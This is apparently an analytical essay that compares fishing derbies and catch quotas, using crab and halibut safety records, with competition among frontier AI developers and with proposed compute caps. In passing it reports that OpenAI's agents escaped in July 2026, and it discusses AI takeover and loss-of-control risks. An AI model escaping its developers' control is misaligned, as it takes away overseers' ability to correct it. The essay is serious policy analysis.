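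Quotas can still affect the total yearly catch indirectly. Derby fleets had sometimes exceeded the catch limit, but in the first year of quotas, boats left about 10 percent of their halibut allowance uncaught, according to official figures that Knapp cites. The total may rise over a longer period. EDF's *North America's net gains* reports that catch limits under catch shares rose by 13 percent after five years and 19 percent after ten, which it attributes to recovering fish stocks.

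The AI workers who called for pacing want to be able to slow the yearly growth in models' capabilities. In a fishery, the catch limit restricts how much is caught each year. Dividing a limit among AI developers might give each less reason to rush, but if the limit were high, their models could improve as much each year as before.

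## Did ending the derbies save lives?

Once halibut and crab crews no longer had to race, they could wait out a storm, get some sleep and carry less gear. Most researchers who have studied the deaths think this made fishing safer. But few people died in any one year, and other safety measures arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to say how many lives the quotas saved.

### A large fall in a small number

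The figures most favorable to quotas come from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). After individual quotas began in 1995, the death rate in the Alaska halibut fishery fell by 81 percent and the rate of search and rescue missions fell by 47 percent, according to *Occupational Fatalities in the United States Commercial Fishing Industry, 2000-2009* (Lincoln and Lucas, 2010).

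The comparison covers 1991 to 2000, four years of derbies and six of quotas. In that time, 17 people died fishing for halibut or sablefish, by the counts in a NIOSH report for the North Pacific Fishery Management Council. Nobody died in the first three years of quotas. With so few deaths, one capsized boat can change the result considerably.

The NIOSH researchers then extended the record to 2015, and the improvement became much less clear. Another 15 people died between 2001 and 2015, and in some of those years the death rate was higher than in the derby years. The trend over all 25 years is a decline of about 3 percent a year. But if the risk had never changed, chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong about 69 percent of the time.

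This does not show that quotas had no effect. A steady trend line is a poor test of a change that came all at once in 1995. A fall of 3 percent a year, if real, would also halve the risk in 24 years. The record includes only four derby years, and the researchers had to estimate crew sizes. They concluded that quotas had probably made the work somewhat less hazardous.

Coast Guard records also show fewer deaths after the derbies ended. *Transition from Open Access to Quota Based Fishery Management Regimes in Alaska* (Hughes and Woodley, 2007) counts 33 boats and 14 lives lost in the halibut and sablefish fisheries from 1989 to 1994, and 27 boats and 11 lives from 1995 to 2005. It describes the second period as six years, but the dates span eleven. If the dates are right, deaths fell from about 2.3 a year to 1. Over roughly the same time, the number of halibut boats fell from 3,450 to 1,279,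 which would have reduced deaths even if each boat had stayed as dangerous as before. On the other hand, each remaining boat fished on more days.

In the early 1990s, under a 1988 law, the Coast Guard also began to require life rafts, emergency radio beacons and immersion suits, which keep a person warm and afloat in cold water. Lincoln and Lucas report that Alaskan fishing boats kept sinking at about the same rate from 1991 to 1998, but the share of people aboard who survived rose from 73 to 93 percent.

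Better equipment probably explains part of the improvement in halibut fishing's safety, but perhaps not all of it. The death rate across all Alaskan fisheries fell by 38 percent during the 1990s (Lincoln, 2009, *Improving Commercial Fishing Vessel Safety Through Collaboration*), less than half the fall for halibut. In surveys from 1997 and 1998, which Hughes and Woodley cite, 85 percent of quota holders said that quotas had made halibut fishing safer. But Erickson (2023), in *Fishing deaths continue to decline*, an article for Alaska's labor department, notes that although halibut deaths fell after the change, nobody could establish a direct cause.

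### Why crab boats capsized

Bering Sea crab is a better test because the two main safety measures came almost six years apart. The Coast Guard began dockside checks in October 1999, while the boats were still racing, and quotas followed in 2005.

Crab boats are about 115 feet long on average and carry five or six people. They fish with pots, steel cages about seven feet square that weigh 750 to 850 pounds empty. On the way to the fishing grounds, the pots stand on deck in stacks 13 to 27 feet high, and in winter ice builds up on them. Each extra pot raises the boat's center of gravity and pushes the hull lower in the water, so the boat is less able to right itself after a wave.

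Lincoln and Woodley's *Review of Safety Under the Crab Rationalization Management Program* reports that 73 people died in these fisheries from August 1990 to March 1999. Fifty of them were on 12 boats that capsized or sank, and another 18 went overboard. The death rate was about 770 a year for every 100,000 full-time workers, compared with an average of about four for all American workers. The crab figure adjusts for the short seasons by counting time at work, so 50 people who each fish for a week count as roughly one full-time worker.

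At least eight of the 12 boats were carrying a load of pots to or from the fishing grounds when they sank. In the derby, overloading was a cheap way to catch more crab. Lincoln explains that a captain who normally carried 120 pots could add 24 more and raise the boat's catching power by a fifth. Rebuilding the hull to carry them safely could cost a million dollars or more. Owners were also under growing financial pressure as crab stocks declined. The average boat's yearly income from crab fell from $1.75 million in 1990 to $0.7 million in 1995–1998.

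The equipment rules of the early 1990s did little about this, because equipment such as a life raft helps a crew survive a capsizing but does not make one less likely.

### Fifteen minutes at the dock

State officials already visited crab boats before each season to check their tanks. From October 1999, Coast Guard inspectors came along, and each visit took 10 to 15 minutes. The inspectors went over the boat's stability letter, which states how many pots it can safely carry, with the captain. If the boat had too many pots aboard, or its survival equipment was missing or out of date, they could forbid it to leave until the crew fixed the problem.

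The inspectors aimed to reach 60 to 70 percent of the fleet. They found only one or two badly loaded boats each season, so the checks probably worked mainly by deterring captains from overloading. The share of boats with serious faults in their survival equipment fell from about half in the first season to less than 5 percent five years later.

The crab industry supported the checks, largely because they made the competition fairer. The race went on, but a captain who left pots on the dock for safety now lost less crab to captains who took risks.

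For the next five years, no crab boat capsized, and the only deaths were three people who went overboard. Then, on January 15, 2005, the Big Valley capsized after leaving Dutch Harbor, and five people died. Its stability letter allowed 31 pots of 600 pounds each, but it was carrying about 55 pots of 780 pounds each, or about 43,000 pounds of steel on deck instead of 18,600. Inspectors had twice found the Big Valley overloaded in earlier seasons and told the crew to take pots off, but they had not checked it before this trip.

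### Which measure deserves the credit?

Lincoln and Lincoln and Woodley together give enough detail to divide the deaths into three periods:

| Rules in force | Seasons | Deaths | Deaths per season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derby, no dockside checks (1990–1999) | 9 | 73 | 8.1 |
| Derby with dockside checks (1999–2005) | 6 | 8 | 1.3 |
| Quotas with dockside checks (2005–2010) | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |

By this count, almost nine-tenths of the fall in deaths came before quotas.

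Other counts differ a little from the table's, but not enough to change the overall pattern. Hughes and Woodley give 77 deaths for 1991 to 2005, four fewer than the first two rows combined, possibly because their count leaves out the last months of 1990. Lincoln and Lucas give 12 deaths for 2000 to 2009, including seven in two sinkings. The table's sources describe only one fatal sinking in those years, that of the Big Valley, which killed five people. Much of the difference probably comes from a second boat that these sources do not treat as part of the fishery.

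The raw counts exaggerate the effect of the checks because they don't account for how much time crews spent fishing. The death rate, which does, fell by 60 percent, from 768 per 100,000 full-time workers in the 1990s to 305 in 2000–2006. There were also other new precautions besides the checks. The Coast Guard stationed rescue helicopters near the grounds for the two main seasons, and from 2001 the state could delay an opening by up to 48 hours if bad weather would hamper rescues.

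Lincoln wrote the 2009 article with two Coast Guard safety officials, and all three had spent years developing safety programs for Alaskan fishing boats. They were not neutral when they concluded that the major improvements came with the checks. But the kind of accident that became rarer supports their conclusion. The inspectors were looking for overloaded boats, and fatal sinkings fell from 12 in nine seasons to one in the next six. The one boat that sank was overloaded and had missed its inspection.

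The added effect of quotas is harder to measure because so few deaths were left to prevent. Excluding the Big Valley, the average was 0.5 deaths per season before quotas and 0.4 after them. The further fall does not seem to come from less fishing. The two main crab fisheries had about 3,600 boat-days (boats multiplied by days fished) a year in the first quota seasons, compared with at most about 3,850 a year from 2001 to 2005. The earlier figure is an upper limit because it assumes that every boat fished on every open day.

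The checks and the precautions that accompanied them therefore deserve most of the credit for the fall in deaths among crab fishermen. Quotas may well have prevented some deaths too, but the numbers of deaths are too small to show it.

### Fewer pots and more sleep

The effect of quotas on the work is easier to see. Lincoln compares the 1992 season, a derby, with the 2005 season, which was under quotas. The fleet caught almost the same amount of red king crab in both, 16.9 million pounds in 1992 and 16.5 million in 2005. But the average boat carried 294 pots in 1992 and 177 in 2005, and the number of pots its crew hauled per day fell from 107 to 37.

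Lincoln and Woodley found a smaller change when they compared the last derby seasons with the first quota seasons. Daily hauls per boat fell by 32 percent for red king crab and 17 percent for snow crab. The results differ partly because Lincoln and Woodley put the average boat's fishing time in the first quota season at 16 days, while Lincoln put it at 26. Their snow crab figure may also be too low, because it includes the unusually slow season of 2001. Without that season, the drop is about 28 percent.

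In 2007, boats leaving Dutch Harbor carried on average 77 percent of the pots their stability letters allowed. The average rose to 82 percent in 2008 and 85 percent in 2009, so the safety margin was shrinking. The letters were also 11 years old on average, and the investigation of the Big Valley had found that pots had become much heavier since naval architects wrote most of the letters. A boat could therefore carry fewer pots than its letter allowed and still have too much weight on deck.

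Fishermen told Lincoln and Woodley that they now got more sleep and no longer stayed up for three or four days at a time. Nobody had verified this across the fleet. Crews still worked long hours to finish quickly and save money, and many had their jobs because they could work fast for long periods.

Some of the improvement may have come from which boats stayed in the fishery. The number of boats fishing for red king crab fell from 251 in 2004 to 89 in 2005. The smallest boats left at the highest rate, and some owners who left had probably put off repairs for lack of money. The remaining crews also got more practice with the gear, because they worked for months each year instead of days or weeks.

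The evidence on injuries is thin. *Assessment of Safety in the Bering Sea/Aleutian Island Crab Fleet* (Lucas, Case and colleagues, 2016) covers the eight seasons from 2005/06 to 2012/13. The Coast Guard received reports of 65 injuries in that time, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Finds Crab Fleet's Safety Much Improved* (2016). One was fatal, one was severe and 12 were serious, and most of the others were minor or moderate. All eight seasons came after the derby ended, so these figures cannot show whether injuries became less common.

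### Did crews stay in port when the wind blew?

Deaths are too rare to show clearly whether quotas change how much risk crews take. Trips in bad weather are far more common, and severe weather contributed to 61 percent of fatal boat losses in the United States from 2000 to 2009. In a 2016 *PNAS* study, Pfeiffer and Gratz found that West Coast sablefish boats set out in high winds much less often after the fishery adopted individual quotas.

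Pfeiffer and colleagues later repeated the analysis for sablefish and extended it to seven more fisheries. They counted a day as windy if the average wind speed at a boat's port passed a regional threshold, which was 7.5 meters per second (about 17 miles an hour) on the West Coast and 10 meters per second (about 22 miles an hour) for Alaskan crab boats. Where they could, they compared each fishery with a similar one that kept its old rules.

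Sablefish is the most informative case because, in the late 1990s, the same boats fished under two kinds of rules within a single year. Each year, managers held a derby of ten days or less, followed by a short "mop-up" season in which each boat had its own catch limit. Compared with the earlier derby fishery, the rate of high-wind trips was about 70 percent lower in the mop-up seasons and about 40 percent lower after full quotas began in 2001.

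Results elsewhere varied widely:

| Fishery | Change in the rate of high-wind trips under quotas |
|---|---|
| Alaska snow and Tanner crab | Down about 44% |
| West Coast sablefish | Down about 40% |
| Gulf of Mexico red snapper, grouper and tilefish (two fisheries combined) | Down about 35% |
| Atlantic scallops, smaller boats | Down about 24% |
| Alaska red king crab | No clear change |
| Pacific whiting | No clear change |
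| West Coast groundfish trawl | Up more than 50% |

The crab results are less reliable than the others because Pfeiffer and colleagues had no suitable fishery to compare them with. They also urge some caution about the Gulf and groundfish results because those fisheries and their comparison groups may already have been following different trends.

The economists also estimated how much extra revenue a crew would have to expect before it was as willing to leave port on a windy day as on a calm one. Under quotas, it was about $30,000 for a sablefish trip and $70,000 for a red king crab trip. They could not calculate a meaningful figure for the derbies in these fisheries. During the derbies, many crab boats made only one trip a season, so a captain who waited a day could lose nearly all of the season's catch.

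A plausible explanation for the increase among groundfish trawlers is that they had not been in a derby. Before quotas, they had a catch limit for every two months, which spread their fishing over the year. Quotas let them catch their fish in fewer days, and many also took part in other fisheries where they still had to compete for the catch. Red king crab crews also had a reason to hurry, since they wanted to finish before starting on snow crab, and many whiting boats had to leave for the pollock season in Alaska. Quotas reduced risk most where a very short season had forced crews to go out in any weather and where they had no other deadline afterwards.

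### Deaths under quotas

Ending a derby does not remove the ordinary dangers of fishing. Of the 15 people who died in the halibut and sablefish fleet from 2001 to 2015, seven drowned in four boat losses, and severe weather contributed to all four. Another four fell overboard, none wearing a flotation device. The other four died in accidents on board or at a dock, including one from an accidental drug overdose.

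Clam boats off the East Coast have had individual quotas since 1990. Several sank within about two weeks in January 1999, and crew members died. Lincoln and Lucas count seven more deaths in the sinking or loss of five clam boats in the Northeast from 2000 to 2009.

Two later sinkings in the Alaskan crab fleet killed eleven people, more than had died in the crab fishery from October 1999 to October 2010. The Destination sank in February 2017, killing all six of its crew, and the Scandies Rose sank on the last night of 2019, killing five of the seven people aboard. NIOSH's *Commercial Fishing Safety in Alaska*, with figures up to the 2019/20 season, still gives an average of less than one crab death a year since 1999. Adding these eleven deaths to the ten earlier ones would bring the average to about one, so NIOSH may not have counted both boats as crab fishing. Either way, the average is far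 below the eight a year of the 1990s.

The crab quotas also gave captains new reasons to hurry. To protect jobs in fishing towns, the program requires boats to deliver part of their catch to particular processors or regions. Processors set delivery dates in advance because keeping workers waiting is expensive, and some captains told Lincoln they now had to "race" to meet those dates. In 2007, a fire disabled one of the two floating processors due to work in the northern region. Deliveries fell behind, and ice temporarily trapped three crab boats outside the harbor at St. Paul.

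By 2010, processors had become more flexible, and Lincoln and Woodley no longer considered the delivery dates a safety problem. They still worried about the rules on where to land crab. Some boats had reportedly taken greater risks because of these rules in each of the program's first five years, and Lincoln and Woodley asked for an exemption in emergencies.

Longer seasons made the dockside checks harder to carry out. In the derby, most of the fleet was in port just before the opening, so a small team could inspect many boats in a few days. Under quotas, boats left at different times. Regulators responded by requiring every crab boat to have a current safety decal, and captains had to call the Coast Guard 24 hours before leaving with pots aboard. Coast Guard cutters, which had spent 10 days a year supporting the crab fishery, now spent 135.

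Lincoln and Woodley recommended keeping both the quotas and the checks, because each addresses a danger that the other can miss. A quota gives an owner less reason to load 55 pots instead of 31, but the captain could still be relying on an out-of-date stability letter. An inspector can discover that at the dock but can't control whether the crew fishes through a storm two weeks later. Outside evaluators in AI companies, the first step in Amodei's plan, would be more like the dockside inspectors. They might catch a dangerous model, but the companies would still have the same reasons to hurry.

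## Are AI developers in the same kind of race?

A frontier developer that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals, as a cautious halibut crew did. Quotas ended the halibut derby because managers could divide the catch among the crews before anyone left port. But AI developers compete for something harder to divide, and they have no total limit to share out. Their failures could also hurt people outside the race.

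| | Halibut derby | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The prize | Pounds of fish | Customers, and perhaps a lasting lead |
| What extra speed brings | A larger share of the catch | A better chance of coming first |
| What one side's gain costs the others | A pound for every pound | Customers and rank, but not knowledge |
| Total limit | A new one every year | None |
| Who is in danger | Mainly the crews | Possibly everyone |
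| After a disaster | Other boats fish on | Perhaps no second chance |

### A share of the fish, or first place

A derby paid each crew roughly in proportion to its catch, and the boat that caught the most had no special claim on the next season's fish. AI developers may be competing for rank instead. If the first company with a very capable model wins most of the customers, or uses the model to build better ones before anyone catches up, second place could be worth far less than first.

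A prize for coming first does not by itself make competitors spend more. If a developer's chance of winning a single prize equals its share of the industry's spending, its expected profit follows the same formula as a halibut boat's in the contest model. A developer that cares only about expected profit would then spend as much on racing as a boat owner. Ending the race is different, because first place cannot be divided the way a catch can. Fishery managers can promise each of ten boats a tenth of the fish, while developers could at most agree to divide the money that first place brings.

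A lead may also help a company without settling the contest. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, covers the range of possibilities with one number, κ, which measures how much the prize depends on arriving early. If T is the month in which a developer reaches the goal, then

a developer's chance of the prize = e^(−κT) ÷ the sum of e^(−κT) over all developers

When κ is zero, the winner is random and speed makes no difference, but when κ is very large, the first developer to arrive almost certainly wins. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses 0.075 in the main example. At that value, a developer with a year's lead over two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if it had no lead.

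### No limit to use up

Halibut crews shared one catch limit, so every pound one crew landed left less for the others. AI development has no such shared limit. One company's discovery does not reduce the number left to find, and it often helps rivals, who can copy it.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, but it does not set a limit either. According to Gan, the companies agreed to internal safety controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary and does not restrict how fast anyone develops AI.

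If governments capped the whole industry's yearly compute without giving each developer a share, companies would have a new reason to hurry, since whoever used compute first would leave less for the rest.

A blog post, *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), argues that overfishing is easier to solve than an AI race because the damage eventually changes people's incentives. Nobody profits from an overfished sea, everyone can see the collapse, and fishermen who meet year after year can punish those who cheat. Halibut fits this account only in part. The stock was in good shape, so depletion did not end the derby, and crews kept racing until the government changed the rules. But because the seasons repeated, a crew that lost one opening could try again at the next, and managers who set the limit too high could lower it the following year. A developer that believes the first winner will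 stay ahead permanently does not expect a second chance.

### Who bears the danger

A skipper who set out in a storm risked the boat and the lives of everyone aboard, including deckhands who had less say in the decision. Rescuers took risks too. A crew that stayed in port was safe, but an AI developer cannot protect itself from a catastrophe by staying out of the race. Economists normally expect investors who face great uncertainty to wait. Tan argues in *The Suicide Region* that this reasoning fails when one competitor's mistake would ruin them all.

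Suppose, for example, that three developers each have a business worth $100 billion, and the winner of the race will gain another $100 billion. Two are already racing, with a 30 percent chance of a disaster that would ruin all three. If the third joins, the chance of disaster rises to 35 percent, but the third developer gets a one-in-three chance of winning the extra $100 billion.

staying out = 70% × $100 billion = $70 billion

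joining = 65% × ($100 billion + $33 billion) ≈ $87 billion

The third developer gains by joining, although it would have its full $100 billion if nobody raced.

Not every model of an AI race includes shared danger. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety move faster and save money, but they alone suffer if something goes wrong. This is close to a skipper's position in a fishing derby. It may fit a faulty product that drives customers away, but not an AI system that escapes its developer's control and harms strangers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would leave less time to learn how to control such systems and would draw money and effort away from that work.

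Halibut quotas also gave their holders a stake in the health of the stock, because each share allows a larger catch when the stock is healthy enough for managers to raise the limit. A compute permit, a proposed right to use a stated amount of compute for AI work, would not automatically give its holder a similar stake in safety. If the government raised the cap, permit holders could train larger models whether or not anyone had learned to make them safe. They would share everyone's interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but each would bear only part of the harm its own research might cause. A government could give them a more direct stake by raising the cap only as safety research progressed.

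### An early model: skill minus safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early formal model of an AI race while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a level of skill between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest score wins:

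score = skill − safety

The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI. Here e is enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d ÷ μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1 ÷ n, and in that case it has only added d to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

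s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this is greater than 1, teams choose complete safety. When there are more teams, each is less likely to win, so it gives less weight to the danger it adds.

With μ set to 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
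| Its own skill | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk throughout the table. The risk is lowest when nobody knows anyone's skill, because a team that finds itself weak, or sees a rival close behind, has a reason to skimp on precautions. But at the lower level of enmity, teams that know everyone's skill are safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams can lower the risk, though, when skill matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own skill, because the winner is then more likely to be skilled enough to win while taking precautions. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk is about 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five.

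The model doesn't include time, so it can show how rivals might cut precautions to come first, but not how much sooner the AI would arrive. It also suggests a possible drawback of quotas. If equal shares of compute narrowed the gaps in ability between developers, μ would fall, and skimping on safety would do more to decide the winner.

### More firms, more speed

A more recent paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), models firms that want to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. It assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that AGI might cause a catastrophe. Each firm must divide its money and people between speed and safety. The resources it puts into speed raise its chance of coming first, while those it puts into safety make a catastrophe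 less likely but delay the firm's arrival at AGI.

If more firms divide the same total resources, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a certain number of firms, AGI is worth less than nothing to them on average, but they still race for it. Dziuda explains, in a summary from the university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This reasoning resembles the example of the three developers.

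In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. But when there are few firms, it can also lower the risk of catastrophe, because they spend part of the increase on safety. A tight limit on each developer's compute could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Halibut quotas did not involve this trade-off, since a crew with a smaller quota had just as much time to wait out a storm.

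Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues differ from Gan on what one firm can achieve alone. According to UChicago Harris, if one company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's main example, when one of three developers cuts capabilities research almost to nothing, the other two only reduce theirs from 50 percent of their compute to 35 percent. The industry gets about a quarter of the safety benefit it would get if all three made the same cut. If the prize were smaller, rivals could even respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

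### Prize or shared danger?

Gan also separates the two main reasons to hurry: developers want to win, and others bear most of the danger. The main example follows three developers from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any one of the developers would destroy the value of all three.

| How developers choose their speed | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
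|---|---|---|
| They race for the prize | 18 | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 37 | 33% |
| A lottery awards the prize, but each counts only a third of the danger it adds | 55 | 12% |
| They adopt the common speed that is best for their joint profits | 69 | 6% |

(The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

Removing either cause slows the race considerably because each strengthens the other, and removing the prize for speed slows it more. A developer that bears only a third of the danger it creates is more willing to trade safety for any private gain, and the prize is by far the largest private gain in the example.

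These figures rest on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and chose κ so that racing developers would spend half their compute on research. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent instead, shared danger accounts for slightly more of the gap than the prize does, averaged over the two orders of removing them. The model also leaves out what customers pay developers during the race. That income is the part of the AI business most like a catch of fish, so the model probably overstates how much of the competition is about rank.

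### Has competition weakened safety work?

All these models assume that developers under pressure give up some safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people behave this way. Participants raced an opponent and chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Their choices depended on the opponent's last move and on who was ahead, and players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. Unsafe players risked only their own winnings, much as skippers gamble with their own prospects, so the experiment does not show how people would treat a danger to everyone.

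Much of the evidence about real companies is testimony. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asserts that when a competitor announces a breakthrough, developers rush out their own releases and often cut short planned safety evaluations. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in the race to build self-improving models, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. His accusation is worth taking seriously because he worked at both companies, but neither statement is a measurement. Showing that competition shortened a particular test would require the original schedule, the actual schedule and the reason for the change, and companies seldom publish all three.

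Competition might also improve safety. Anthropic has long argued that a company competing on safety can push its rivals to become safer too, in a "race to the top". *Two Anthropics*, a commentator's essay, contends that this claim now conflicts with what the company has become, as its annualized revenue grew from nothing to about $10 billion in three years. Rapid growth gives a company more to lose by delaying a release, but does not prove that it tested less.

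But competition has evidently not prevented companies from taking on new safety commitments. OpenAI paused its model training after its agents escaped in July 2026, and in September five of the accord's six signatories agreed to outside audits while still competing to build the best models. Competition may have more influence on whether companies keep their commitments when a rival pulls ahead, and the accord has no penalties for those that don't.

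### Is "race" the wrong word?

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Lawfare, 2026), law professors Arbel and Tokson reject the comparison with a race altogether. They argue that AI has no finish line, that a leader's knowledge soon reaches its rivals, and that customers switch easily between models, so a temporary lead is worth little. They write mainly about the United States and China, but much of their reasoning also applies to companies.

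Their best evidence is that one developer's advances spread to its competitors. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept the method secret, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models to train their own.

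Leaks weaken the reason to race. In Gan's model, if all developers published every finding immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the speed that is best for them as a group. But a delay before findings spread restores part of the reward for getting ahead. At Gan's value of κ, a four-month lead like the one o1 had would raise a developer's odds of beating a single rival by about 35 percent. Arbel and Tokson also accept that a lead could last if AI systems could improve themselves, though they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let others catch up. They wrote that in May 2026, and by September Amodei was arguing that AI's help in building its successors had already made progress drastically faster.

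The lack of a finish line is a weaker objection. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that compete indefinitely, and the firms can still end up racing. Each firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's does. Knowledge of how to keep AI safe advances at a steady speed g, while the firms' top speed is 1. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of that knowledge, both face a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the danger is constant while they are ahead, two cutoffs determine what happens:

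lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

When the rate of disaster is below the lower cutoff, a firm earns more by racing than it would if both kept pace with safety, so an agreement to keep pace does not hold. Between the cutoffs, each firm will do what it expects the other to do, whether that is racing or holding back. Above the upper cutoff, permanent racing by both firms is not stable, because a leader would gain by slowing for a time even if its rival never slowed. When α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

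Shared danger can slow a race. A halibut crew had no reason to slow down when another crew overloaded its boat, but an AI developer whose own profits depend on avoiding a common disaster may hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same. Secrecy makes this harder. Fudenberg and Koh show that if firms can hide new models for a while, a firm that breaks an agreement to hold back can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

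Arbel and Tokson warn that the belief in a race rewards speed over caution, and they favor measured pacing of frontier development. They do not claim that developers are taking their time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), also mainly about governments, argues that racers overestimate what they would win and provoke their opponents into racing too. If these arguments are right, the prize is smaller than the competitors think, but they will still hurry as long as they believe in it.

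### Is the present pace about right?

Some defenders of fast development accept that companies compete hard but doubt that this makes AI advance much faster than society should want. They argue that the people advancing AI receive much of the benefit and bear much of the risk, so their interests are close to everyone else's. Governments also slow progress, for example through export controls, and may do so too readily because politicians take the credit while the whole world shares the harm from delay.

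One test of this view is whether developers ask for limits on everyone, as they would if they wanted a general slowdown but could not risk slowing down alone. In September 2026 they moved a long way toward doing so. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another.

The result counts against the defenders, but not decisively. An endorsement requires little of a firm, and Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of established firms. In the UChicago Harris summary, Bueno de Mesquita instead suggests that common rules relieve firms of the pressure to sacrifice safety. Firms could have both motives. The pace that suits the companies jointly is also not necessarily the best one for society. Gan's figure of 69 months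 maximizes the developers' own profits, and it doesn't account for what customers would lose by waiting or the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes a more direct case for speed. It compares developing AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since people now alive will die without the medical advances such AI might bring. If only their interests count, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. But under many of the assumptions the paper considers, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly. A company in a close race would give up a lot by pausing then, so even people who accept this argument have a reason to want some way of slowing the race.

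### Which prizes could quotas calm?

Quotas would work best where the prize, like a catch of fish, can be divided into shares. Suppose developers earned their money mainly by running models for customers, and each had a fixed share of the industry's compute. None could serve more customers than its share allowed, so releasing a new model a month early would bring in little extra business. Some competition would remain, because the company with the best model could charge the highest price, much as the first boat to a good fishing ground gets the best fish.

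A prize for first place is much harder to deal with. In Gan's formula, only the gaps between arrival dates affect the odds of winning. If a limit on research compute delayed all three developers by a year, each would still have a one-in-three chance, and getting a month ahead would improve those odds as much as before. In the main example, that improvement is worth about 2.5 percent of a developer's expected payoff. It would be worth 5 percent if leads were twice as decisive, and nothing if customers and knowledge moved so freely that a lead gave no advantage.

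Developers would look for that month in areas the limit did not cover, such as better training methods, just as boat owners bought bigger engines when managers capped the number of boats. A limit that covered every important kind of research could still slow them all down, but it would have to work despite a strong temptation to cheat. A halibut crew that secretly landed too much fish gained only what the extra fish sold for, while a developer that secretly did too much research might gain the whole prize.

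## What could an AI quota limit?

A halibut quota limits a boat's catch but lets the owner choose the hooks, crew and fishing days. Most of the limits people proposed for AI in 2026 instead restrict what developers put into their research, such as compute or help from their newest models, but not how capable the next model may be.

The policy writer Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sorts the proposals into three groups: limits on inputs, safety standards that developers must meet before going further, and speed limits that allow only so much progress at a time. Each of the main proposals has a rough counterpart in fishing:

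| Proposal for AI | What it limits | Similar fishing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research | An input | Limit on days at sea |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | An input | Required days in port |
| Waiting period before a new model may help with research | An input | Ban on the newest gear |
| Ceiling on how capable a model may be | The output | Catch limit |
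| Ceiling on assessed risk | The expected harm | Safety check before leaving port |

### Capping the share of compute

The most detailed plan for a compute cap is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project published in November 2026. Under the plan, a company would record every job that runs on its chips, sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to check. It would then keep capabilities research below a set share of its compute.

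In their example, a company without a cap uses about 66 percent of its compute to improve capabilities and 19 percent to serve customers. Under the cap, it uses 20 percent for capabilities and 51 percent for customers. The share for research that does little for capabilities, including much safety work, rises from 4 to 11 percent.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a stricter cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. An intelligence explosion is a period when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, so each advance speeds up the next. This is a rough, model-based estimate that assumes companies obey the cap. Larsen and Dean think a year would probably be too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and they want governments to use the time to arrange something more durable.

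A cap like this resembles a limit on days at sea. An owner who is allowed to fish for 15 percent of the year has about 55 days, but can still choose how powerful a boat to use.

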